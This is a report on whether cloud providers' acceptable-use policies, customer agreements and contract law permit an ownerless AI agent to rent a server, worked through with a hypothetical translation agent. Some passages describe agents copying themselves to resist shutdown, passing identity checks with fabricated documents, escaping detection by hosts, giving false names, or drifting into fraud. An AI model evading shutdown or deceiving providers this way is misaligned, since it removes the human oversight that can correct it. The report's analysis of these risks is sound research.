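# Whether acceptable-use policies forbid a well-behaved AI agent with no human owner

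## What is an AI agent with no human owner, and which rules govern its server?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and acts through digital tools with little or no human direction. It can browse websites, write and run code, answer messages and, if somebody has given it the means, spend money. It has to run on a computer, which is very often rented. Renting out servers, storage and networks on which customers run their own software is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The best-known providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Their written contracts presuppose an account holder, the person or organisation that is the provider's customer, pays the bills and replies when the provider writes.

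An ownerless agent is an AI agent that no living person or functioning organisation directs or answers for in practice, whatever the law says about title to the software. Such an agent could in principle keep running by earning enough to pay for its server after the person who launched it has died, or it might never have had a person behind it. If it pays on time and harms nobody, whether the provider's contract and the law on identifying customers forbid it to stay depends on the rule. Some rules concern what the software does, some concern who may hold the account, and others let the provider end the arrangement without proving that anyone did anything wrong.

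### Self-sovereign agents

The computer scientists Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe a closely related kind of system. They define a self-sovereign agent as a lasting AI system that can "autonomously sustain its own operation". It obtains the resources it needs, decides how to spend them, and plans and acts online with no need for a human to stay involved. It has four properties:

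- Operational independence: it performs tasks without a human watching in real time.
- Resource autonomy: it earns, manages and spends enough to keep running without a fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move or copy itself between computers, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it can change its behaviour, strategies or tools when its surroundings change.

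An ownerless agent need not have all four. An agent that runs on a single server, pays for it and never copies itself matches the second of the paper's four levels of independence, where an agent funds itself but still depends on a particular host or on an account that requires proof of identity. Qu and colleagues call this dependence a choke point, because shutting down the server can disable the agent however much money it holds. Not every self-sovereign agent is ownerless, either. In one arrangement they sketch, the agent regularly pays part of its surplus to its developer, and a developer who collects the profits is a fairly obvious person to hold accountable.

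The paper's list of remaining obstacles to such agents differs between versions. The version of 16 March 2026 lists four. Nobody has shown that agents can support themselves in real markets over long periods. Online platforms check identities, use CAPTCHAs and ban automated accounts. Attackers can plant text that tricks an agent into handing over its money. And an agent that rewrites its own strategy may make it worse. In the version of 13 April, Qu and colleagues keep the first and last but replace platform rules and attacks with the lack of tests that count an agent's costs as well as its revenue, and the way small errors accumulate over long tasks.

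The March version cites the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark built from freelance projects, as part of its evidence that agents can cover their costs on a range of tasks. The April version instead cites it to show that leading agents completed only about 2.5% of such projects. That figure describes 2025 agents and is a poor guide to current ones. For hosting, the more relevant change is that the April version no longer lists platform rules as an obstacle. Both versions include the choke point at the host.

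### Why the host matters

Other work on AI systems spreading outside human control also treats the host as an obstacle. *RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, breaks self-copying into its component skills. In one test the model has to sign up for an AWS account, with simulated email and text-message checks. In another it has to use a fabricated identity card and matching photograph to pass a simple version of the know-your-customer (KYC) checks that businesses are required to make on their customers' identities. The models did well at navigating computing providers' websites but failed the identity check completely. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 says that by that summer two leading models succeeded more than 60% of the time across 11 of the 20 evaluations, though they still struggled to keep a server once they had one. These were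 simplified exercises with models now well out of date, so they are better evidence of where researchers expected models to have difficulty than of how much difficulty models would have today.

*Personality self-replicators*, a 2026 Alignment Forum post by eggsyntax, considers the same barrier from the perspective of someone who wants to shut an agent down. Its first suggestion is that the hosting company switch off the server, which "works fine" so long as the agent is visible on the open web and uses a typical host. But somebody has to notice the agent first. Eggsyntax concedes that an agent that does no visible harm and uses modest resources would hardly stand out, since it looks like any other web application on a cloud server.

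A harmless customer who pays is the hardest case for the claim that hosting providers are a barrier. A provider can shut down a server, but it is much less clear that it would want to, or that its contract gives it a reason to. If the rules cover only spam, theft and unpaid bills, hosting is a barrier to bad behaviour but not to an ownerless agent that behaves well. If the rules also require a responsible person, hosting is a barrier to that agent too, provided somebody finds out that it has no owner. Qu and colleagues think central control of this sort "affects prevalence, not existence", because an agent can spread itself over several providers and countries. That may be right about the most capable agents, but it doesn't settle what happens to an agent with a single server and a single account.

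### What "no owner" can mean

People use "ownerless" for at least three different situations, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

Having no human owner can mean that nobody holds legal title to the agent. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, discusses the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that when one agent creates another without human instructions, the new agent belongs to nobody. Fagan disagrees and thinks ordinary property law can assign an owner. Either way, an agent can have a legal owner who doesn't know it exists.

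An AI agent can also have no human owner in the sense that nobody is in charge of it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design, imagines agents that run on blockchains and carry on after their human dies or loses the keys, or after the online collective they belong to dissolves through apathy. In this account, the agent at first behaves exactly as before, but no human monitors or corrects it, so any later drift in its behaviour goes unseen. These agents run on infrastructure with no off switch, whereas a mainstream cloud provider can shut a server down. But a cloud server also keeps running after a customer dies as long as the payments continue, so the change can go unnoticed there too.

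"Having no human owner" can also mean that nobody can find the owner. Fagan's example is an automated newsletter that collects articles, emails them to subscribers and takes payment. If the record of who owns it were lost, the newsletter would keep going out as before. Somebody might be collecting the money, in which case the newsletter is anonymous but still has a person in charge.

The definition of an ownerless agent above uses the second meaning, that nobody is in charge. But a provider may be unable to tell this from the third meaning using its customer records. An account that pays its bills and never replies to messages may belong to an heir who does not know the agent exists, to an owner in hiding, or to nobody.

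How the agent came to have no one in charge also matters. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a system for registering agents, separates agents set up from the start to act on their own behalf from those that have become detached from a human. Under its scheme, the first kind could never register, and the second would lose their authority when their credentials expired. Agents don't need to be on any such general register to use a rented server today, but the distinction helps in reading contracts, because a term that applies when an account is opened may not cover an account that was opened properly and later lost its holder.

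### A translation service with nobody behind it

Suppose an agent runs an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, on a single rented server. It sells translations through a website. Customers paste in text and pay a small fee, and the agent returns the translation, handles complaints and pays the server bill from its earnings. Because it runs its own copy of the model instead of using an AI company's online service, no AI company can cut it off, and the host is the main party that can shut it down. *Personality self-replicators* recommends, among other precautions, that hosting services look for servers that make frequent calls to AI companies. That precaution is weaker here because this server makes no such calls.

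Qu and colleagues give a simple condition for such an agent to support itself, that its expected revenue at least match its running costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The terms on the right are the costs of model use, outside tools, the server and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. Prices for this business are hard to find, but prices for similar ones give an order of magnitude. The paper cites a figure of about one dollar an hour for running an agent on MiniMax M2.5, a low-cost model, or roughly $730 for a month of continuous work. Forkast, a news site, reports that the hosting company Cloudways charges $4.99 to $79.99 a month to host an agent, with model use billed separately. At the upper price, the total is about $810 a month. The agent in the example would pay for both in one server bill, and $810 is only a stand-in for that bill, since a machine powerful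 enough to run a large model might cost a good deal more.

The same paper mentions an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week. At that rate, it would earn about $870 a month, leaving about $60 after $810 in costs, not counting transaction fees and failed attempts. Income is the weaker of the two estimates because it rests on one person's account of one week of blogging, not translation. Running Unattended, a business that an AI operates in public, had no revenue by the end of its second day, and according to its log, another AI-run business still had none after about 200 days. The monthly figures are therefore an assumption that keeps the example going. The size of the margin doesn't affect whether the rules forbid the agent, since an agent that cannot pay would lose its server for nonpayment, as any other customer would.

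The service can lose its human, or come into being without one, in three ways.

In the orphaned case, a person or company opened the account and has since died or been dissolved. The name on the account was accurate when the provider accepted it. There may well be an heir, or a state with a claim to the leftover property, but nobody has taken charge.

In the self-registered case, the agent opened the account itself, on no one's behalf. This is the purest case of an agent with no owner, and the one with the least practical evidence. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) argues that everything today's agents do ultimately depends on a human who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the cryptographic keys. Running Unattended fits that description, since a human set up its accounts, handed over a prepaid card and stepped back. The business still has an owner while that person is alive and able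 to answer for it. If they died and the card kept working, it would become an orphaned case.

In the company-held case, the account belongs to a legal entity with a registered name, so the provider has a real customer, but the entity has no human members or managers. Whether company law allows such an entity to exist is a separate question. Xu assumes that even a shell company or a trust still depends on human directors or beneficiaries.

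In all three versions, the agent is honest towards the outside world. The example excludes agents that steal, attack other computers or defraud third parties, because the rules against those acts apply whoever owns the software. It does include deceiving the provider, because a self-registered agent may have to give a false name to get an account.

This report assumes that the agent behaves well, but it may not continue to do so. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent focused on revenue could discover that spam or fraud earns more than honest work, and they think safety training reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) adds that an AI with no identifiable owner might function normally for a long time while the world changes around it. A provider could reasonably worry about either possibility, but the risk of future misconduct and a current breach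 are different grounds for action, and contracts cover them in different provisions.

### The documents and the kinds of term in them

Several documents, not all written by the same party, govern the translation agent's server. The customer agreement is the main contract between the cloud provider and the account holder, and covers payment, liability, and how either side can end the arrangement. The acceptable-use policy (AUP) is the part of the contract that lists prohibited uses of the provider's services. It is usually short and has its own web page. Service terms add rules for particular products, so renting a plain server and using the provider's ready-made AI tools may carry different obligations under the same account.

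The bank, card company or payment processor also has its own terms. An agent that follows all of its host's rules can still lose its server if its card stops working, or if it loses its account with the service that collects its customers' fees. Paying in cryptocurrency may let it avoid the card company, but only if the host accepts it.

Public law applies alongside all of these. It determines who can make a contract, and it can require a provider to identify its customers or to refuse some of them, whatever the contract allows. Far more often, though, a provider's contract forbids things that are legal.

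Three kinds of terms in these documents matter for an ownerless agent. A conduct rule forbids an act, such as sending spam, whoever does it. A provider would apply such a rule to the translation agent by looking at what leaves the server, so the account holder's death would not affect the result. An account-holder requirement concerns who may hold an account or what the holder must be able to declare, for instance that they are old enough to make a contract. A flawless translation record would not help the agent meet such a requirement. A discretion clause lets the provider suspend or end service without proving a breach and, if the clause is broad enough, without establishing who is behind the account or what the agent has done.

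The consequences also differ. Suspension stops the service temporarily, while termination ends the contract. Some contracts allow a cure period, which is the time a customer has to fix a breach after being notified. This is of limited use if the account's only contact address is a dead person's inbox.

The acceptable-use policy is only part of the contract, a fact that much of the argument about whether a provider "allows" ownerless agents overlooks. The policy consists mostly of conduct rules, so it is the natural place to look for a ban on something an agent does. The customer agreement is more likely to contain any requirement that a person or company be responsible for the account, as well as the provider's power to end the service at its own discretion. An agent might therefore comply with the whole policy and still have no right to the account, or have a valid account that the provider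 is free to close.

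## Do acceptable-use policies prohibit anything such an agent does?

The acceptable-use policies of AWS and Google Cloud do not forbid AI agents. A translation service that did honest work for honest customers could run on either platform without breaking its policy. It could still break a few clauses, mostly because of what customers ask it to translate and how it looks for new customers.

The AWS policy (AWS, 2021) prohibits six kinds of use and does not mention AI, bots or automation. It was last revised on 1 July 2021 and was still in force on 3 August 2026. The Google Cloud policy in force on 15 October 2026 prohibits nine kinds of use across the company's cloud services and adds rules for particular products such as Google Maps. Both companies also hold customers responsible for what they let others do. An AWS customer may not "facilitate or allow others to use" a server in a prohibited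 way, and Google's wording is similar. The table compares the two lists, with an example of how the translation agent could break each rule.

| Prohibited conduct | AWS | Google Cloud | How the translation agent could break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal or fraudulent activity | Yes | Yes | Charging for translations it never delivers |
| Violating other people's rights | Yes | Yes | Publishing a translated novel without permission |
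| Promoting violence or terrorism | Yes | Yes | Translating recruitment material for a terrorist group |
| Child sexual exploitation | Yes | Yes | Translating such material for a customer |
| Attacks on computers and networks | Yes, for any system | Yes, for malware and for attacks on Google's services | Breaking into other customers' servers for extra computing power |
| Spam | Yes | Yes | Emailing thousands of businesses to offer its services |
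| Hoaxes and other deceptive items | Not listed separately | Yes | Circulating a fake news story to attract visitors |
| Altering or circumventing the host's service | Not listed separately | Yes | Disabling the software that measures its usage |
| Testing the host's service for limits or weaknesses | Not listed | Yes | Probing Google's systems for a way around a usage cap |
| Breaking the terms of other Google products | Not listed | Yes | Using the server to scrape another Google product against its rules |

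A human running the same business could break every one of these rules in the same way. Some other hosts may prohibit things that AWS and Google do not, so the result for these two may not hold for every provider.

### The clauses most likely to catch a harmless agent

The agent can run a website and answer complaints without breaking either policy, but it also has to find customers. Sending an offer to thousands of strangers is spam under both policies, even if the agent's translations are good. AWS's clause covers messages, promotions and advertising as well as email, so posting the same advertisement on hundreds of forums would probably count too. A human founder might be tempted to do the same, but an ownerless agent has nobody to tell it to stop.

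Customers might also cause the agent to break a policy. Somebody could ask it to translate a marketing email, then send the translation to a million addresses from another server. AWS prohibits facilitating spam and Google prohibits generating it, so the agent might be in breach without sending any messages. A provider would struggle to show this, because the agent's server handled one ordinary text. The same problem arises if a customer submits a phishing message, which tricks the recipient into giving up a password, or a copyrighted book that the customer has no right to translate.

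When AWS decides whether somebody has violated its policy, it may consider the customer's "ability and willingness to comply", including any processes for preventing or removing prohibited content. An agent that screens incoming texts and refuses suspicious ones has such a process, and the clause does not require a person to operate it. But the clause concerns the customer's ability and willingness, and a customer who has died has neither. Apart from a duty to cooperate in remedying violations, this clause is the only part of AWS's policy in which the lack of an owner could count against the agent. Even then, AWS would first need to suspect that something prohibited had happened, because the clause does not make it a violation to have nobody in charge.

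The ban on illegal activity is the broadest clause in both policies because it covers every law that applies to the business. The business could break some of those laws because nobody is in charge of it. This would happen if the country where its customers live requires online traders to publish the name and address of whoever runs them, or if the business owes tax and nobody files a return.

An agent that sells translations but fails to file a required tax return might also be breaking the acceptable-use policy, depending on how one reads the clause. AWS forbids customers to use its services "for any illegal or fraudulent activity". On a narrow reading, the agent uses the server only for translation, which is legal, and the missing return is a matter between the taxpayer and the state. On a broad reading, the whole business, including its use of the server, is unlawful until the agent complies.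 The narrow reading seems better, since the broad one would put any company with a late tax return in breach of its hosting contract. A provider looking for a reason to act could still rely on the broad reading. A false name at sign-up might also count as fraud, depending on what the contract requires of an account holder.

Google prohibits customers from testing its services to "find limitations or vulnerabilities" unless the contract allows it. This could apply to an agent with thin margins, which has good reason to find out how much it can use before Google starts charging. Ordinary measurement is allowed, because as of 28 July 2026 Google Cloud's Service Specific Terms, which set rules for individual products, let customers run their own benchmark tests. Systematically looking for gaps in Google's usage limits would be harder to defend as benchmarking.

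Google's list includes the word "deceptive", but the clause is about distributing viruses, worms, corrupted files, hoaxes and similar items. It would be a stretch to apply it to a business whose website doesn't tell customers that no human is involved. A site that invented a founder, with a photograph and a life story, would be more likely to violate the clause, but the translation agent is honest and would not do that.

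Unlike the others, Google's ninth prohibition incorporates the terms of other Google products. If the agent used its server to reach another Google product and broke that product's terms, it would also break the cloud policy. The agent could therefore lose its server for violating a ban on automated use in an unrelated product's terms. It can avoid this by not using those products, which a translation business with its own model doesn't need.

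### Google's sentence about AI agents

Google added a sentence to its policy between 23 June and 15 October 2026, stating that the policy applies when a customer uses "Agentic AI Services or AI Agents". The archived versions in Google Cloud (2025), dated 13 October, and Google Cloud (2026), dated 9 February, contain the same nine prohibitions but do not mention AI agents. The version online on 23 June 2026 does not mention them either.

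Google probably made this change in October. According to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*, a page from a service that tracks changes to companies' contracts, Google also extended the restrictions in its main customer agreement to AI agents, in a version dated 12 October 2026, and it may have changed both documents together. ConductAtlas uses an AI model to write its summaries and labels them as unread by any person, so they are better evidence that a change happened than of its exact wording.

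The policy takes its definition of AI agents from the Service Specific Terms. The version of 28 July 2026 defines them as "goal-oriented" systems that perform tasks "on behalf of Customer in a supervised or autonomous manner". The definition covers only systems that the customer creates, orchestrates or initiates "within an Agentic AI Service", which means Gemini Enterprise (Google's platform for building and running agents) or any other agentic features of Google Cloud.

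This definition includes agents that act autonomously among the things a customer may create, and the new sentence applies the existing rules to them. Google would have had no reason to explain which rules agents must follow if it had meant to prohibit them. The sentence also links to a page that Google says gives examples of how the policy applies to agents, along with "guidelines and recommendations". This suggests that the page illustrates the existing rules rather than adding prohibitions, though an example could still show that Google reads a word such as "deceptive" more broadly than its place in the list implies.

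The translation agent probably falls outside the definition. It runs its own model on a plain server and uses none of Google's agentic products. In the self-registered case, it is also hard to say that the agent acts on behalf of a customer. The new sentence would then make no difference to it, but the nine prohibitions would still apply, because they cover every use of the services.

Google has rewritten the Service Specific Terms since July, so the definition may have changed too. A Google Cloud documentation page on abuse monitoring refers to a Section 34 on "Google Frontier Models", but Section 34 of the July version covered Apigee, a product for managing software interfaces.

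The Service Specific Terms require more of the customer than the acceptable-use policy does. They make the customer solely responsible for what an agent does and for "exercising judgment and supervision" to prevent harm when the agent is doing real work. The additional terms for the Business edition of Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise* likewise make the customer solely responsible for supervising agents and for all their actions. An ownerless agent running on these products would have nobody to supervise it.

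Google had been selling agents and assigning these duties for more than a year before its acceptable-use policy mentioned agents. It first added terms for agentic services on 8 April 2025 and defined those services in early 2026, according to Google Cloud's change log. This timing suggests that the policy's new sentence brings existing products under existing rules.

The agent would face more rules if it used Google's models instead of its own. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (17 December 2024) applies to products that refer to it, and the Service Specific Terms make it part of the acceptable-use policy for Google's generative AI services. Those terms also forbid customers from using the services in a website that people under 18 are likely to visit. A cheap public translation site could easily attract schoolchildren with language homework, so this rule might be a problem for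 the business whether or not it has an owner. Running an open-weight model on a plain server avoids this rule.

### Rules against automated users and hidden owners

Some companies have rules against automated or non-human users. *Is this use of Cursor Cloud Agents permitted under Cursor’s terms?* (tanght1994), a developer's question on the user forum for the AI coding tool Cursor, describes one such rule. According to the post, Cursor's acceptable-use policy, as updated on 11 August 2026, forbids access "through automated or non-human means", including bots and scripts. Taken literally, that would exclude any AI agent, with or without a human owner.

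In practice the rule may be narrower. The developer had an AI product with about a million users and wanted it to call Cursor's coding agents through Cursor's official programming interface. Someone replied on the forum that this sounded "just fine". If the reply is right, the ban is aimed at bots that get in some other way, such as by operating the screens meant for people. A forum reply is weak evidence of how a company would interpret its contract, but the narrower reading also makes commercial sense, since a programming interface exists for programs to use.

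Cursor's rule covers Cursor's own service, not a server rented from somebody else, so it would matter to the translation agent only if the agent used Cursor, perhaps to repair its own code. A cloud provider could hardly adopt the same rule, because customers routinely use scripts to start and configure servers, and they rent servers so that software can run unattended.

Google Cloud forbids customers of a training service from extracting data with "robots" or similar tools. Like Cursor's rule, this one doesn't apply to rented servers. It also restricts copying data, whether or not AI is involved, so a customer could break it with a simple script.

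Google comes closest to requiring a human user in its acceptable-use policy for Google Workspace, its office software. Customers may not set up an account for a business function, instead of for a human being, in order to share files. An organisation that gave an AI agent its own Workspace account to exchange documents could be in breach. The rule is older than the current interest in agents and seems to be about shared accounts, such as one for a sales department.

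The rule's scope has grown slightly. In October 2025 it covered Workspace and the education edition, and by February 2026 Google had added Cloud Identity, a service for managing users' logins. An organisation may use Cloud Identity to control who can log in to its cloud servers, so the rule now comes closer to covering infrastructure. But it still limits which user accounts an organisation may create and why. It does not require a human to be in charge of a server, and a translation agent on a single machine does not need to create file-sharing accounts.

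Google Cloud's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2019), last modified on 3 September of that year, has a rule against hiding ownership that applies only to Looker Studio, a tool for making charts and reports that Google renamed Data Studio in April 2026. Customers may not use the tool with the intent to deceive users by impersonating somebody or by "concealing your ownership or primary purpose". This rule seems more likely to affect an ownerless agent, but the nine general prohibitions that apply to Google's servers contain no such clause.

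Even if they did, the translation agent would probably not break the clause, which requires an intent to deceive users. An agent that truthfully says it has no owner, or says nothing about the matter, isn't trying to deceive them. The clause would apply to an agent that made up an owner to seem trustworthy, and could also apply to a human who secretly ran a service and passed it off as ownerless.

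Google's limit on cryptocurrency mining applies to rented servers. Mining means using computing power to maintain a blockchain in return for newly issued coins. The restriction is in Google's customer agreement rather than its acceptable-use policy. According to ConductAtlas's summary, customers may not mine without Google's prior written approval, and since October 2026 the rule has expressly covered mining by AI agents. AWS's acceptable-use policy has no equivalent.

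The translation agent does not mine cryptocurrency, and accepting payment in it is not mining. But an agent that had to cover its own costs might look for a way to make money from its server's spare capacity at night. Mining would be an obvious idea, and it would put an otherwise harmless business in breach. The rule on mining is an ordinary conduct rule, and so is another in the same set of restrictions, which forbids using the services or an AI agent to avoid fees. That rule could apply to an agent that opened one free trial after another to escape its bill.

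### Hosts that sell to users of AI agents

Companies that rent out computing specifically for AI agents have had more reason than general providers to decide what to require of the people behind those agents. E2B, for example, describes its product as a "cloud runtime for AI agents", an environment where an AI model can execute code. Its *Terms of Service* (2024), last modified on 4 December of that year and still in use in September 2025, contain 17 prohibitions. None forbids an agent to act autonomously or requires anyone to monitor it. Most are familiar bans on malware, fraud, illegal material and interference with the service.

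Two of E2B's rules could still matter when nobody is in charge. Users may not misrepresent their affiliation with a person or organisation, so an agent that pretended to work for a company would break the terms even if it paid and behaved well. Users also may not use an account without authorisation. This rule could arguably cover the orphaned case, where the agent keeps running on a dead person's account, but only if the agent counts as a user. Under the terms, the user is the person or company that agreed to them, which would make the agent software that the account holder left running.

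Cloudways (2026), part of the cloud provider DigitalOcean's set of contracts, goes much further in its terms for managed AI agents, last updated on 13 October. The customer is solely responsible for everything the agent does, "whether autonomous or triggered", including any skills the agent develops by itself. The agent must follow DigitalOcean's acceptable-use policy and all applicable laws, including those on automated decisions, consumer protection, data protection and licensed professions. Like Google's terms, these allow for autonomy and hold the customer responsible for the consequences.

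But Cloudways also makes customers responsible for "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". It says this includes setting clear instructions and limits, granting only the permissions the agent needs, and "reviewing its actions and communications". A customer who has died may have done the first two but can't keep reviewing what the agent does.

Whether a lack of oversight would itself be a breach is debatable. "You are responsible for" can mean that the customer bears the loss if something goes wrong, in which case a harmless agent causes no problem. Cloudways writes "you must" for some other items in the same list, which suggests that it chose a weaker phrase here. But the list is headed "AI Agent-Specific Obligations", and the oversight clause spells out what the customer has to do. The reading that customers must oversee the agent seems somewhat stronger, since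 a clause that only assigned losses would hardly need to mention reviewing the agent's communications.

If oversight is a duty, reading a sample of translations every month might be enough for a translation service, because the stakes are usually low. It is harder to describe the oversight as appropriate if nobody ever reads any translations. The clause does not say that a human must do the reviewing, so a customer could perhaps assign it to a second AI system. That might help in the company-held case. In the orphaned case, the customer has died and can no longer arrange this, although an arrangement made earlier could continue.

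Of all these terms, the oversight clause comes closest to banning ownerless agents, but it wouldn't apply to the translation agent as described. Cloudways customers have to connect their agents to a model provider with their own access keys, whereas the translation agent runs its own model. The clause would cover it only if it moved to a product designed for agents, where the host expects somebody to supervise it.

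## Must a person or company stand behind a cloud account?

Cloud contracts require a customer who can legally make a contract, and under the main rules on automated contracting an AI agent cannot be that customer. An agent can still click to accept the terms and pay the bill, but it has a right to the server only if its acceptance can be legally attributed to a person or an organisation. Attribution is much easier if a human opened the account and later died than if the agent opened it on nobody's behalf.

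### What the account holder declares and promises

At the start of the AWS customer agreement (AWS, 2026, version of 1 June 2026), customers declare that they are "lawfully able to enter into contracts", for example because they are not minors. Anyone who signs up on behalf of a company also declares that they have legal authority to bind it. Using the services is enough for the agreement to take effect, so users make these declarations even if they never click "I Accept".

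Google (2025) is less explicit. The Google Cloud Terms of Service of 13 October 2025 are a contract between Google and "the entity or person agreeing to these terms". People who accept on a customer's behalf warrant that they have full authority to bind the customer and have read and understood the terms, but people who sign up for themselves make no separate declaration about their capacity. ConductAtlas lists a version from October 2026, so the current wording may differ.

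Opening an account has few practical requirements. AWS asks for a valid email address and a valid form of payment, both of which an agent could have, and normally allows one account per address. The more demanding terms determine who bears the consequences when something goes wrong.

An AWS customer is responsible for everything that happens under the account, whether or not the customer authorised it. Google also makes the customer responsible for "any use of its Account". A living founder would therefore be responsible for whatever the translation agent did, including things nobody had planned.

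AWS customers also give an indemnity, a promise to cover AWS's losses if a third party makes a claim over their use of the service. This includes lawyers' fees and the time AWS's staff spend responding to subpoenas. If a business sued AWS because the agent had mistranslated a contract, AWS would expect its customer to pay. If no person or company stood behind the account, AWS could recover only what it could get from the agent's funds.

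Tax creates a smaller problem. AWS can require the information it needs to determine whether it must collect sales taxes, and Google can require any tax identification that the law demands. Many ordinary customers have no business tax number, so an agent without one would not be unusual. But it would probably have to give a country or an address, and an agent with no owner has no obvious answer.

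AWS's sanctions clause requires customers to warrant that neither they nor any party that "owns or controls" them is subject to sanctions. An ownerless agent has no owner who could be on a sanctions list, but a customer must still give the warranty, and AWS may be unable to tell whether an account has no owner or a hidden one.

A founder also can't solve the problem by signing the account over to the agent. AWS forbids customers to transfer the agreement without its written consent, and any transfer made without it is void. Customers also may not transfer their login credentials to "any other entity or person", although they may share private keys with agents and subcontractors who work for them. Customers can probably let software use a key, but that doesn't make the software the account holder.

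### Azure and two German providers

Microsoft's Azure subscription agreement could allow an orphaned account to come under new control. Customers who sign up with an email address from an employer or school represent that they have authority to use that organisation's domain, and the organisation may take control of the account. If the translation service's founder had used a work address, the employer could take over the account after the founder's death. The agent would then have an owner again, but the employer might not know the account existed until it took over.

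The German web host Netcell-IT defines a business customer in its *Terms and Conditions* as a natural or legal person, or a partnership with legal capacity (the ability to make a binding contract). This definition leaves less room than Google's "entity" to argue that software might qualify.

The *General Terms and Conditions* of Informaten, another provider that contracts under German law, allow it to ask for evidence if it reasonably doubts a customer's age, capacity or authority to represent somebody else, and to block the service in the meantime. If the customer lacked capacity, Informaten may refuse further service and reverse the transaction under the German Civil Code. Its *Terms and Conditions* also require customers to keep their identity and contact details up to date, which they cannot do after they die.

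AWS does not list doubts about a customer's legal capacity among its grounds for suspension. To act on such doubts, it would have to treat the matter as a material breach or possible fraud, or use its general power to end the contract on notice. Informaten can act on the doubt alone, before it knows whether there has been a breach.

### How contract law treats a program that clicks "I accept"

Programs have been making contracts for decades, and American law expressly allows it. The main state law is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an electronic agent as a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing it. Two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of" their actions.

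The rule concerns electronic agents "of the parties", a phrase kept in one state's enacted version, the West Virginia Legislature's *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction*. The act also defines a transaction as something that takes place between two or more persons. When a translation agent fills in AWS's sign-up form and receives an automatic confirmation, the rule therefore applies only if the agent is acting for a party.

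The argument that the agent itself could be that party is weak. It relies on the act's definition of a person, which includes individuals, companies, trusts and estates, and ends with "any other legal or commercial entity". A program that sells translations is commercial, and in everyday English it might be an entity. But everything else on the list is a human or an organisation that the law already recognises, and the act defines programs separately.

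In its official comments, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws reasons that a program is a tool with no will of its own, so the intention needed for a contract has to come from the people who program and use it. The attribution rule, which decides whose act an electronic record is, exists partly to prevent anyone from treating the record as the machine's own. The drafters foresaw programs that could learn and rewrite their own instructions, and they expected courts to interpret "electronic agent" with that in mind. This makes it easier to count a modern AI agent as an electronic agent, but it doesn't make the agent a customer.

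The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar limit. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, by the law firm Proskauer, quotes the Act's condition that an electronic agent's action must be "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Proskauer also points out that it is difficult to derive intention from a machine's programming and use, because the developer who programs an AI tool and the customer who uses it may want different things. An ownerless agent makes this harder, since it once had a developer but may have no user.

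Agency law, which governs people who act for others, doesn't make up for the missing owner. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) start from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law. It defines agency as a relationship in which one person (the principal) agrees that another (the agent) will act on their behalf and under their control, and the agent consents. Desai and Riedl argue that software cannot give this consent, so an AI agent isn't a legal agent. An AI agent with no owner also has no principal.

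Under the Restatement, if a human buyer secretly acts for somebody else, the seller can hold the buyer to the contract, because the seller was relying on the buyer to perform. If an AI agent registered its own AWS account, the same rule would make the software liable for the bill. A court cannot enforce a debt against software, so the rule protects AWS only if the intermediary is human.

UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body for international trade law, takes the same approach in its model law on automated contracting. The accompanying guide for countries that want to adopt the law describes automated systems as tools with "no independent will or legal personality". Under the model law, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed its formation. The system's actions are attributed to a person under whatever procedure the parties agreed on. If they agreed on none, the actions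 are attributed to the person who used the system to take them.

To find that person, UNCITRAL suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled it, who benefited from the action, the type of contract, and normal practice in the trade. The person need not have known about the particular action, and cannot avoid responsibility just because the result was surprising. The model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. Standard contract wording is also unfinished. The May 2026 draft of *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) still awaited approval by the European Law Institute.

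The best-known court decision is *Quoine v B2C2*, from Singapore's Court of Appeal in 2020. After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, a trading program belonging to the company B2C2 sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that they rested on a mistake B2C2 knew or should have known about. The majority held Quoine liable for reversing them. Because the program did only what it was programmed to do, the judges looked at what its programmer knew and intended when writing it.

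*Quoine* supports considering the state of mind of the human behind a program, but it helps little with an ownerless agent. B2C2 was a company with an account, so there was no question about who the customer was. The court also relied on the program being predictable, whereas the programmer of an AI agent may not have foreseen that it would rent a server, let alone on what terms.

Some expect the law to change. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, predicts that AI agents will use contracts and even courts to pursue their goals, despite lacking legal personhood. If a court recognised an agent as a contracting party, the agent could truthfully accept AWS's agreement. Existing rules treat an agent as someone's tool and offer little guidance on agents with no owner.

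### Who is the customer if the agent signed up for nobody?

If an AI agent opened its own account, a court might find no contract, because an agreement requires at least two persons and AWS would be the only one. The agent would then not breach AWS's terms, since nobody had agreed to them, but it would also have no right to use the server. AWS could switch the server off without notice or a cure period, because those protections belong to a customer.

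A court might instead decide that the contract binds whoever started the agent. Suppose a programmer gives the agent some money, tells it to support itself by selling translations, and then has nothing more to do with it. Months later, the agent rents a server from AWS. Some of UNCITRAL's factors favor binding the programmer, who deployed the agent and chose its purpose. Others weigh against it, because the programmer no longer controls the agent and receives none of the income.

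The programmer could not get out of the contract just by showing that the rental was unexpected. An optional article in the model law stops the other side from relying on an action that the responsible person could not reasonably have expected, but only if the other side knew, or should have known, that the action was unexpected. AWS would see an ordinary sign-up, so it could probably hold the programmer to the contract.

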